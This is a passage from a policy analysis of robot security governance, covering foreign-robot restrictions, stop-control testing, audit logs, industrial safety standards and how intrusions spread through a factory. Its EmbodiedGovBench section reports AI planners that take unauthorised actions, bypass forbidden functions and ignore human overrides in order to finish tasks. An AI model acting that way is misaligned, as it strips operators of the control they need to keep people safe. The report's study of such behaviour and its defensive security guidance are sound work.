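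Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate risk that remains even if every robot is perfectly secure. If American warehouses and arms factories relied on Chinese robots, China could withhold spare parts in a crisis. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made this argument about industrial robots, including those in the defence industry (FDD, 2025). Quartz (2026) reports that China dominates the world market for humanoid and four-legged robots, which makes the concern plausible. It is also easier to act before thousands of companies have built their operations around one supplier.

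These arguments support restricting companies that a hostile government can control, but they don't justify applying the same rule to a Swedish lawn mower or a Japanese delivery robot. Supporters could answer that a company can hide Chinese ownership behind a subsidiary in another country, and that a rule covering every country is harder to evade. Conditional Approval lets in some of the harmless products, but only if their manufacturers promise American jobs.

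### What it leaves alone

Attacks on robots so far have mostly exploited ordinary mistakes that American companies also make. In their finding, the agencies cited a 2026 flaw in household robots, apparently the one in DJI's vacuums. But SharkNinja, an American company, made nearly the same mistake, and the Vision 60 robot dog, which also had flaws, comes from an American company too. A domestic-content test would not have corrected the flaws in either company's robots.

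Having fewer suppliers could make robots less secure. A warehouse that can't buy a new foreign robot may pay more for an American one, keep an old robot past the end of its support, or buy a model authorised years ago. American manufacturers would also face less competition, and so less pressure to improve their security. But a larger home market might give them the money to hire security engineers. There is no evidence yet on which effect is stronger, since the restriction is only a few months old and applies only to new models.

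Critics can fairly call much of the scheme industrial policy. The questions about hiring and floor space have little to do with whether a stranger can control a robot, and many supporters say they want more than security. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of favourable comments, Evan Beard of the robot manufacturer Standard Bots calls robotics "a technology America must lead and own". Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs and humanoids, praises the FCC for supporting the domestic industry as well as national security. Both companies benefit when foreign competitors leave the market.

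There is still a security argument for the restrictions, because American factories would reduce the risk that another country could cut off supplies. The government may decide that this is worth higher prices. If so, it should judge the policy by how many robots and parts American factories produce, and not assume that those robots are harder to hack.

### The narrower rule for cars

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule addresses a similar problem in cars, which also carry cameras, microphones and network connections. It applies to software and communications hardware with a link to China or Russia. Sidley contrasts the rule's gradual introduction with the robot listing, which took effect at once.

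| Rule | What it restricts | Origin that counts | Buyers affected | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List entry for robots | New models of mobile ground robots | Any country outside the United States, by place of manufacture and cost of parts | Everyone except the federal government | 28 July 2026 |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Certain software and communications hardware in cars | A link to China or Russia | All buyers of covered cars | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware |
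| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Humanoids | Foreign adversaries, including China | The Pentagon | Not law in early December 2026 |

The car rule is better aimed at remote control and spying because it focuses on the parts that communicate or drive and on the governments that cause the concern. It applies to Chinese driving software, even in a car assembled in Michigan, but not to a Chinese seat frame. The robot rule counts a part comparable to the seat frame according to its price, and doesn't count the origin of the software.

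The car rule is harder to apply, since a manufacturer has to trace who wrote its software and who controls each supplier. It also does less to reduce dependence on ordinary parts such as motors. And it would not make a car secure by itself, because American programmers can also make mistakes, such as failing to require a login. The FCC has moved slightly in the same direction with a rule against certain chips and similar components from companies named on the Covered List, in force since 13 October. Wiley explains that the rule applies only where the named company could not itself get an authorisation for the finished product.

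### China's version of the same argument

China also wants fewer foreign parts in its robots. In 2023 its industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots that called for a secure and reliable supply chain by 2027. The China Computer Federation's 2025 meeting called for domestic supply chains. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the government had also told state-owned companies, in a confidential document, to replace foreign software in their computer systems by 2027.

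Chinese officials have similar reasons. American export controls have cut China off from some advanced chips, so its concern about dependence comes from experience. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in one of its AI chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Each government suspects the other country's companies of building hidden access into their products, and neither can easily prove that its own companies have not done so.

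A factory in Hangzhou that used a G1 in the summer of 2026 was as exposed to the Bluetooth flaw as a laboratory in Boston with the same robot, even though the factory's manufacturer and cloud service were both domestic. Buying from a domestic manufacturer may have reduced the factory's concern about American espionage, but it did not protect the robot from an attacker within Bluetooth range, such as someone in the car park.

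A robot rule modelled on the one for cars could restrict hostile governments' access to updates, cloud services and remote controls, and leave mechanical parts such as gearboxes to trade policy. It would still need a companion rule requiring every manufacturer, including American ones, to show that unauthorized users can't log in to its robots.

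## How can principles be turned into tests, records and working stop controls?

A buyer has little reason to believe a manufacturer's claim that strangers can't log in to its robots until somebody has tried to. Other governance principles have the same problem. For example, the principle that a person must be able to stop the robot gives little assurance until an engineer has built the stop control and someone has tested it and kept the results.

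Five principles recur in proposals by researchers, lawyers and standards committees: assigned responsibility, limited permissions, human override, traceability and safe updating. Suppose a company operates 20 delivery robots in a business park, where they use pavements, lifts and one road crossing. One manufacturer supplies the robots and their updates, and a separate cloud service relays commands and stores records. The company could put the principles into practice as follows.

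| Principle | Control | Evidence that it works | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned responsibility | A named person and a deputy for each decision, on every shift | An unannounced call at night reaches someone who can stop the fleet within five minutes | Operator |
| Limited permissions | Each credential works only for listed robots and functions | A tester tries one robot's credential on another robot, and a former employee's account, and both fail | Manufacturer and cloud service |
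| Human override | A stop control that does not depend on the AI model | Stopping distances from several hundred trials | Manufacturer for the design, operator for the site |
| Traceability | A protected audit log | An investigator reconstructs a staged incident from the records alone | Operator, manufacturer and cloud service, each in part |
| Safe updating | Signed updates, released in stages, with a way back | A robot refuses an altered update and returns to its previous version in a drill | Manufacturer |

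The company that holds the evidence is often the one that would look bad if a test failed. The operator can test the stop button, but it normally has no right to probe the manufacturer's servers. Before signing the contract, the operator should ask for the manufacturer's test results or for permission to send its own tester, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

### Who may do what in a fleet of 20

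The operator also has to decide who may take each action. One reasonable division would be this.

| Action | Who may take it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Change software | The manufacturer signs the update, and the operator's fleet manager releases it | Two robots receive it first |
| Grant permissions | The operator's security manager | Permissions expire, and nobody can approve their own |
| Stop one robot | Anyone beside it, or any attendant on duty | The button on the robot needs no login |
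| Stop all 20 | Any attendant on duty, or the manufacturer during an attack | The credential for this can't start or steer a robot |
| Preserve logs | The cloud service, automatically after a collision or a fleet stop; the safety officer at any time | Neither company can delete the records alone |
| Approve a restart | The operator's safety officer, after an inspection | After a suspected attack, the manufacturer must also agree |

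A robot should be easy to stop and hard to restart, because a passer-by who presses the stop button needlessly only delays a delivery, while an attendant who restarts a hijacked robot may injure someone. The remote stop does need a login, since otherwise anyone on the network could halt the fleet, as strangers could halt the Vision 60 robot dog.

The manufacturer may be the first to notice an attack, because it receives data from many customers. But an intruder who stole the credential it uses to stop robots remotely could halt every fleet it has sold. The manufacturer should therefore store that credential separately from the key that signs updates, so that someone who steals one doesn't also get the other.

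Stopping every robot at once can also be dangerous, because one may be on the road crossing and another in front of a fire exit. A normal fleet stop could let each robot clear such places first. The attendant also needs an immediate stop that the safety controller carries out, for cases where an intruder may control the navigation software. Someone then has to push any robot stopped on the road out of the way.

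Attendants need to know which kind of stop they are using. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council recommends a notice at each emergency stop showing whether it stops a zone, a subsystem or the full system, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026). The council also wants any team member to be able to stop unsafe work without fear of reprisal.

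Updates need a slower procedure. Grab, which is piloting delivery robots in Singapore, told a conference panel that it works in simulation and then with a few robots before expanding to hundreds, MLex reported. In the business park, two robots running ten hours a day would accumulate 60 robot-hours in three days. That gives about a 70% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 50 robot-hours, but only about a 6% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. The full fleet would encounter the rarer fault roughly every five days.

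A staged release mainly catches common faults, so the operator also needs a quick way to return to the old version if a rarer fault appears. The manufacturer should block a return to any version with a known security hole, because an intruder could otherwise reinstall that version and exploit the hole.

### Testing the stop control

Before testing the stop control, the operator has to define what counts as a failure. Here, a stop fails if, after the attendant presses the button, the robot travels more than half a metre, tips over, or moves again without an approved restart.

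Let *p* be the probability that a single stop fails. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a control that fails 1% of the time, the probability of 300 successes in a row is

0.99^300 = e^(300 × ln 0.99) ≈ e^(−3.015) ≈ 0.049.

A stop control that fails in 1% of trials would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, and a worse control would do so even less often. After 300 clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular control's failure rate is below 1%.

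Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the shortcut *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the engineer would need more than 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to get it below 1%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people use the control. If attendants stop each robot five times a day, the fleet makes 100 daily stops, and a 1% failure rate would mean about one failed stop a day. An independent backup, such as the button on the robot, would make that less alarming.

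The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an engineer presses the button 300 times on one robot in a dry corridor, most of the trials test the same brakes, battery and radio link. Fifteen trials on each of the 20 robots, spread over slopes, rain, full loads and places with a weak signal, would be much better evidence. One press of the fleet stop counts as one trial of the server, not 20, because a server failure would affect all the robots at once. The count restarts at zero after any update that changes the stop control.

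Even well-designed random trials are weak evidence that a stop will work during an attack. Suppose the stop fails only if a certain network message arrives just as the stop is triggered, which happens by chance in one stop out of 10,000. Three hundred trials have about a 3% chance of including that case, but an attacker who knows about it can send the message every time and make the stop fail. Attackers look for such untested cases, so the 1% limit applies only to ordinary stops.

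The operator therefore needs a hostile test as well. A skilled tester gets a robot, its app and a week to try to make the stop fail, for instance by jamming the radio, flooding the server or joining an attendant's session. The test produces a list of what the tester tried and what happened, but no confidence figure.

Good design can also reduce what the tester has to attack. A button that cuts motor power independently of the main computer still works after someone has taken over that computer. A robot can be designed to stop when it no longer receives an authenticated signal from the control room. This lets anyone with a jammer stop the fleet, but for slow robots on pavements that is probably better than letting a jammer disable the remote stop.

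### EmbodiedGovBench

Physical trials are slow, and a simulator allows researchers to try many more situations. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a benchmark that measures whether people can govern a robot, and not only whether the robot completes its task. It has seven dimensions:

- whether the robot uses functions it has no permission to use
- whether it notices and adapts when its sensors or other conditions deteriorate
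- how it recovers from failures
- whether its rules still hold in a new setting
- whether it stays within its permissions after an update
- how it responds to a human override
- whether it leaves complete audit records

In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see. It could look in a cabinet, but opening the cabinet requires a supervisor's approval. A planner finds the mug whether or not it asks first, so one that opens the cabinet without approval still gets full marks for the task despite breaking the rules.

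Qin and colleagues compared four planners in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, without using physical robots. They ran 125 scenarios, 25 each on permissions, changing conditions, recovery, updates and overrides. One planner chose the actions it rated most feasible, one was designed only to finish the task, and one wrote its own control code. The fourth was the task-only planner with an added filter that checked permissions and software versions, monitored changing conditions, limited recovery attempts and kept a log.

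| Planner | Tasks completed | Unauthorised actions | Updates detected | Overrides obeyed | Overall governance score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility-based | 89.6% | 4.7% | 68% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Task-only | 89.6% | 34.1% | 40% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Code-writing | 88.0% | 34.1% | 40% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Task-only with filter | 69.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |

A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no difference between the three planners without a filter. Two of them ignored every override and finished every task in the override scenarios, which is easier when a robot keeps working after a person intervenes.

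The filter lowered task completion by 20 percentage points, or 25 tasks, but the loss of useful work was probably smaller. Twelve of those 25 tasks were in the override scenarios, where a person had told the robot to stop or had changed its instructions, so leaving the task unfinished may be what the person wanted.

The high governance score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter contains the same checks that the benchmark rewards. Qin and colleagues also wrote the policy tables that determine the right answers. The feasibility-based and code-writing planners are simplified imitations of published designs. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, which Qin and colleagues take as a sign that those scenarios were too easy. Two planners that never detected an override still received full marks on one override measure.

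The paper is also inconsistent about how often the code-writing planner bypasses forbidden functions. Its description of the planner gives a rate of about 30%, but the results give 0.92.

The experiment did not test whether rules hold in a new setting or run the benchmark's fleet scenarios, so it provides no evidence about stopping 20 robots together. Its scenarios involve faults, rule changes and human instructions, not an intruder trying to switch off the filter. An override in a simulator is only a message to a planner, so it doesn't test whether a robot's brakes work on wet pavement or with a heavy load. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. For now, the benchmark is most useful for rejecting planners that ignore people even in a simulation.

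### What an audit log must contain

In the benchmark's permission scenarios, the three planners without a filter scored zero for audit records because none of them logged whether an action was allowed. If robot 14 hit a cyclist at 12 kilometres per hour, twice its speed limit, an investigator would need that information and would also have to compare what people commanded, what the software decided and what the machine did.

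The log should identify the account, device and session behind each command, and include failed logins. It should give the old and new values of each changed setting and name the person who approved the change. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the software that was running, because a version number is easy to fake. It should record the robot's sensor readings, the action the model chose, the safety controller's response and the measured wheel speed. Every entry needs a sequence number and a time from a shared clock, or nobody can fit the three companies' records together.

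*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes software auditability as carrying over unchanged from ordinary AI, but hardware auditability as new. Robot 14's log should therefore also cover the condition of its brakes, motors and sensors, including repairs.

If the speed limit is unchanged, the software fingerprint is correct and the wheel sensor reported 6 kilometres per hour, the sensor probably failed. If someone raised the limit at 3 a.m. from a device that had never connected before, an attack is much more likely. But an intruder using an attendant's stolen password looks like the attendant unless the log also records the device. A camera dazzled by a laser may produce the same readings as a broken one, and the investigator would need the raw images or data from a different kind of sensor to tell them apart.

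### Protecting the log

An intruder with full control of a robot can rewrite an ordinary log. One protection is to include a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The intruder could still recalculate the whole chain, so the robot also has to send the latest fingerprint to a separate computer every few seconds. That computer must not let the robot change what it has already sent.

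Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a stronger method in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over at 2 p.m. finds only the current key and can't forge the entries from 1 p.m. without detection. The intruder can still delete them, so the operator also needs a copy elsewhere.

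Neither method guarantees that entries are true. From 2 p.m., the intruder can make the robot record a false speed with a valid fingerprint. A separate safety controller with its own recorder would help, as would footage from the building's cameras. The companies could also deposit a copy of the log with an outside keeper that must release it to all sides after an injury.

### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to explain a collision also records people who had nothing to do with it. If each robot has four cameras, each recording two megabits per second, the fleet produces about 720 gigabytes of video in a ten-hour day. Much of it would show people walking to work, and anyone with access could follow one person from camera to camera. The attendants lose privacy too, because the log shows how quickly each of them reacts.

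The operator can reduce this by keeping some records longer than others. Commands, settings and software fingerprints take little space and reveal fairly little about passers-by, so the operator could keep them for several years. The robots could overwrite video after an hour unless a collision, emergency stop or security alert causes the system to save it. Europe's machinery law sets minimum periods for keeping some safety records, but it doesn't require an operator to keep every image.

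The drawback is that a quiet attack may trigger nothing. If an intruder watches through the cameras for a week and the operator discovers the login a month later, the video that could show what the intruder saw will be gone. This loss seems acceptable, because a month of stored video would be a valuable target for the same intruder.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore find that organisations keep either too much data or too little, and that informal arrangements for remote access to robots and logs increase the risk. They suggest standard access levels, and retention rules tied to specific events. In the business park, an attendant might see live video but no recordings, while the safety officer could open recordings only after giving a reason, which the system would log.

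### Published standards and plans

Operators would not have to devise their own tests, records and stop controls if standards specified them, but most of the relevant standards are still plans. In China, a committee under the industry ministry released a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence on 28 February 2026. It covers six areas, including complete systems, applications, and safety and ethics, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The system is a framework, and committees still have to write most of the standards in it. Among the related projects that SESEC lists, general requirements for trustworthiness were being drafted, and a specification for managing humanoids over their whole life was still in preliminary research.

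China has since published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), they cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. The standards are recommended, not mandatory, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026).

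Much of their content concerns performance. For example, a humanoid should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time and update its reading of its own body at least 200 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The newspaper also reports a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. An inspector can test whether a humanoid keeps to that limit, but the test would not reveal whether an intruder could change it.

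The parts most relevant to security are further from completion. A standard for remote operation of robots was open for public comment in October. Yin Chengxin of the standards committee's secretariat said in an interview with China Electronics News (杨, 2026) that mandatory safety standards were still being researched, and described plans for a traceability mechanism and an accident database. The ministry's draft guideline proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for unique robot identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

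In June 2026 the committee led the launch of a platform that gives each humanoid an identifier for its whole life, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). By August, more than 28,000 humanoids had one, China Electronics News reported. An identifier makes it easier to find a robot that needs a recall, but it doesn't record what the robot did. Liu says the standard system also doesn't set up regular reports on where companies use their robots.

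On 30 November, China's science ministry also issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for mechanisms that let a person intervene and take over control to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. To test this principle, an engineer would need a stopping distance and a number of trials.

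Singapore has fewer plans but more experience with shared buildings. Its white paper, published in June 2026 with the standards organisation ASTM International, identifies five gaps: data governance and privacy, the safety and reliability of AI, workplace safety, communication between systems, and certification. It presents common fields for audit logs, procedures for incident data and "black box" recorders as things that standards could provide, not as existing requirements.

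Singapore's 2025 standard SS 713 covers data exchange between robots and lifts or doors, and the delivery fleet could use it directly. The operator would still have to limit which doors each robot may open, because otherwise an intruder who controlled a robot could use it to get into the building.

A standard can set the conditions for reducing human supervision. Self-driving shuttles on Singapore's island of Sentosa must keep a human safety driver until the company provides evidence that they meet the cybersecurity and software update requirements in TR 68, the country's technical reference for self-driving vehicles. A similar rule could require one attendant for every two delivery robots until the fleet has passed its stop tests and hostile tests.

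### Sharing incidents between companies

A company with 20 robots will see few serious incidents of its own, so it has to learn from others. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. It removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In 2015, carmakers set up a group to share information about cyberattacks.

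A useful robot failure report would name the component and software version, and describe what the robot did, how the operator noticed and what stopped it. It could leave out the customer's name, the floor plan and the video. Near misses should be reported too, because they are more common than injuries and may have the same causes. For example, a robot that ignored a stop command and hit nobody may have the same fault as one that later hits a cyclist. Reports should also include operating hours, since ten failures in 1,000 hours is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

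Companies have good reasons to stay silent about incidents, because a report may help a competitor or an injured person's lawyer, or reveal an unrepaired flaw to an attacker. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore observe that no shared playbook exists for using data after an incident. A neutral body could receive the full report, immediately warn companies that use the same component, and publish the details after the repair. The law could encourage honesty by keeping the report out of court, as long as the injured person could still demand the original logs.

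But sharing information would not make a company act on it. SharkNinja was slow to fix its vacuum flaw even though a researcher had reported it and DJI's similar mistake was already public. A repair deadline would have helped more than further information. Many near misses also fall outside Europe's reporting duties, so nobody outside the company will hear of them.

### Paperwork or security?

Critics can object that these tables, logs and approvals produce paperwork rather than security. A manager can sign a responsibility table that no attendant has read, and a certificate can describe software that the manufacturer replaced months ago. The lockout rule did not save Regina Elsea at Ajin USA, because nobody made sure workers followed it.

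Qin and colleagues acknowledge that developers might optimise for the team's benchmark while their robots remain ungovernable in practice. They also distinguish a robot's measured behaviour from an organisation's ability to use it responsibly. A robot that passes every override test can still be dangerous if the only attendant on duty is watching 20 screens.

Controls that slow down work also create a risk that staff will bypass them. If an approval takes ten minutes and attendants need it 30 times a day, they will share a password or ask for permanent access, and the log will be wrong even though it looks orderly. An operator should reserve approvals for the few actions that could cause serious harm, and remove functions the robots don't need. Removing the remote function for raising a delivery robot's speed limit, for example, also removes the need for a process to approve that change.

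The objection is strongest against documents that nobody checks, and much weaker against records of a test that an outsider can repeat. The operator can find out which kind it has with a few simple checks. It can stop a randomly chosen robot without warning, try the account of someone who left last month, and ask staff to reconstruct what a particular robot did on Tuesday afternoon. If the old account still opens the control app, a former employee can drive the fleet despite the company's signed policy on departing employees.

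## Who secures a robot in a factory or warehouse?

The manufacturer, the integrator and the operator usually share responsibility for a factory robot's security. The operator is normally also the employer of the people working near the robot. Any of the three could have prevented the attack on the packing line, where an intruder raised the arm's speed limit through a remote-maintenance account. The manufacturer could have required a physical key to change the limit, the integrator could have closed the account after the installation, and the operator could have asked who still had access. The US restriction on foreign robots doesn't cover fixed arms like this one, so an American factory has to rely on standards, contracts and workplace law.

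The main standard for these robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1, which is for manufacturers, treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm without a gripper, a program or surrounding safeguards isn't ready to work. ISO (2025) added cybersecurity requirements only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Part 1 therefore covers a flaw that lets a stranger raise the speed limit, but probably not one that only lets a competitor copy production data.

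Part 2 is for integrators and covers the complete installation, called a robot cell. The integrator has to assess the risks of the particular job, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. An arm carrying a hot metal bolt, for example, presents different risks from one carrying a box of tissues (ISO, 2025). The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular application can be shown to be safe for people working alongside the robot. An intruder may therefore make a safe application dangerous by changing the program or the scanner's settings, without altering the arm.

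The standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to a member of its committee writing in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. It refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on securing safety controls, which relies on the IEC 62443 series. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on that series. Further guidance on Part 2 is still a committee draft at ISO (2026).

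On the packing line, the integrator would list the settings that could injure someone if they were changed, who can access each one, and from where. It would then check those settings before handing over the cell with a handbook that covers cybersecurity and remote interventions. Companies that buy the parts and assemble a cell themselves may not realize that Part 2 applies to them. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that its requirements apply to whoever does the integration work.

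ISO 10218 gives employers much less guidance. The United States therefore wrote its own third part for companies that use robot cells, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that it covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety work, because risks often come from how people use, rearrange or maintain a robot. A similar American standard for users of mobile robots followed in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). It calls for users to manage changes to the site as well as to the robot.

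### Zones and security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Its basic method is to divide a site into zones of equipment with similar security needs and to control every connection, or "conduit," between zones.

The packing line's safety controllers might form one zone, its arms and conveyors another, the scheduling server a third and the office computers a fourth. If the conduit from the server to the arms carries only job numbers and status requests, an intruder on the server can send an arm the wrong job but can't change its speed limit. Safety equipment needs its own zone. If a company can't separate it, the whole zone containing it counts as safety-related, including any connected printer.

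The series grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker | Example on the packing line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident | A technician changes the settings of the wrong arm |
| 2 | Someone with simple methods, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries an old password |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | A criminal group has studied this controller |
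| 4 | Someone with similar skills, far greater resources and strong motivation | A foreign intelligence service targets the factory |

The employer approves a target security level for each zone, based on the risk assessment. The manufacturer supplies equipment capable of a certain level, but the level the zone achieves depends on how the integrator and the employer set up and maintain the equipment. A robot arm capable of level 3 offers little protection if the integrator leaves the default password in place.

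Levels 2 and 3 differ partly in how much the attacker knows about industrial equipment. If the security firm IOActive is right that AI tools can now supply this knowledge, a company that chose level 2 because few people understood its robots should probably reconsider.

### Standards for humanoids

No existing standard fully covers humanoid robots. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around a site, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots excludes industrial sites. A proposal to ISO, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, gave these gaps as the reason for ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for self-balancing robots.

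ISO members were still reviewing the draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Yet in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. Integrators will have to wait longer because their part of the standard is a separate project.

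The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a remote worker does all the steering for, even though an intruder who took over the remote connection could walk it into someone. Until the standards exist, an employer can keep humanoids behind a fence or let them work only when nobody is nearby. This removes much of their advantage over a fixed arm, but it protects people even if the software fails or an intruder takes over.

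### From one robot to the whole company

At the China Computer Federation's 2025 meeting, Li Mohan of Guangzhou University divided the risks in industry into three levels: the single robot, the workshop and the enterprise. According to 陆 and colleagues, Li thought this could help researchers study how risks spread between levels. An intrusion on the packing line, for example, could spread through all three.

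The intruder first gets into one arm through the integrator's old account. Li was concerned about such unauthorised access and about intruders who alter commands in transit to the robot. Either could interrupt the robot's task or make it move dangerously. The worker beside the arm will probably notice first, and must be able to stop it without asking anyone.

Workers shouldn't rely on the robot's status screen, though. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Davide Quarta and colleagues took control of an ABB robot in a laboratory and showed that an intruder could falsify the status its operator sees. An intruder could also make the arm slightly inaccurate, which might ruin products for weeks before a quality inspector noticed.

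If the conduits are badly controlled, the intruder can move from the arm to the scheduling server. Li warned of faulty schedules and abnormal production processes at this level. For example, a conveyor might start before the next station is clear. Each machine would be following an apparently valid command, so the worker at that machine might see nothing wrong. The control engineer should notice that an arm has started sending instructions to the server, which it never normally does. The shift supervisor should have the authority to stop the line at once, even if the alarm may be false.

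The intruder may move from the server to the systems that handle orders, stock and suppliers. Li was concerned that this could lead to bad business decisions and the collapse of a whole production chain. The company's security team should notice unusual logins, and a warehouse clerk may find that the stock records don't match the shelves. A named duty manager should be able to disconnect the site or stop production on the security team's advice.

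The company should decide beforehand who has this authority, because stopping is expensive and a manager who expects to be blamed for a needless stop may wait too long. Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after a cyberattack in 2025, and its factories stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion.

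Intruders often enter through a company's office computers and then move to its production systems. In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency described attackers who had entered a steelworks' network by sending deceptive emails to office staff. They then reached the production network and caused failures that prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly, resulting in massive damage. A factory therefore has to protect its robots from attacks that come through its own office computers.

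### When security gets in the way of safety

A security patch can make a robot less predictable. If it slightly delays the controller's response, the arm may travel further before stopping, so somebody has to check the safety functions before people return to the line. If each check takes six hours and the manufacturer issues a patch every month, each robot cell loses 72 hours a year. Installing the patches once a quarter cuts the loss to 24 hours but leaves some flaws unpatched for up to three months.

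Keeping the safety controller separate is usually the best compromise, because most patches then don't touch it. After a patch, an engineer can check that the digital fingerprint of the safety settings matches the earlier one and run a short stop test. A full validation is needed only if the patch could have affected a safety function. If the patch has to wait, a firewall can block the vulnerable service, although this doesn't help if the intruder is already in the same network zone. A robot that strangers can move, and that nobody can isolate, should stay switched off until it is patched.

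Keeping the safety controller separate also takes discipline. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reprogram safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch to prevent this, but someone had left it in the programming position.

A worker who sees a colleague trapped can't be expected to take off a glove and type a password to stop a robot. IEC 62443 therefore requires that identity checks not prevent a safety function from starting. As on the delivery robots, the emergency stop should work without a login, even when the control panel is locked, but restarting the robot or changing its limits should require a badge or a key.

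According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 also has a new "normal stop" function, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers use the normal stop for routine pauses, an emergency stop in the log is more likely to indicate a real problem.

A security team can also cause an accident by cutting off a robot's access while the robot is moving. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) advises factories to define approved exit states for a robot that loses its authorisation. An arm holding an empty box could stop at once, while one holding a car door might first lower it into a rack. The safety controller should supervise that last movement.

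Remote maintenance is the hardest of these to give up. A specialist in another country may repair a robot in an hour, while a site visit could take two days, during which workers may be tempted to climb into the cell and try to fix the robot themselves. But intruders can also use the specialist's connection. The employer can keep it closed by default, and have someone on site open it to one robot for a fixed time and watch the session. While anyone is inside the cell, the person on site should have sole control of the robot, and the remote specialist should be able to read data but not move the robot.

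### What happens in practice

Microsoft reported in *Cyber Signals* in December 2022 that 75% of the most common industrial controllers in its customers' networks had serious unpatched vulnerabilities. The figure isn't specific to robots, and Microsoft sells products that find such flaws. But it suggests that factories often postpone patches, which would be unsurprising, since installing one may stop production.

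In 2025, the training organisation SANS surveyed more than 300 people who work in industrial security. About a fifth said their organisation had had a security incident in the past year, and about half of those incidents began with unauthorised external access. The respondents were probably more interested in security than the average factory manager, so the survey may not represent smaller companies. It still supports closing remote-maintenance accounts as a first step, which costs little.

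Robots also kill and injure workers in accidents. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them and mobile robots 23.

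Both studies probably missed cases because they relied on short descriptions that mentioned a robot. Those descriptions also might not reveal tampering with the controls. In *Safety and security demand robust governance*, written for the International Federation of Robotics, Heer says experts see more attempts to hack robot controllers, but gives no figures. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

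An employer with a limited budget should therefore first enforce lockout, the rule that Ajin USA broke before Regina Elsea's death. Lockout also protects against hackers, since a remote intruder can't remove a padlock. It doesn't protect people who work beside a running robot, so the employer still needs the network controls for them.

### What the law requires of employers

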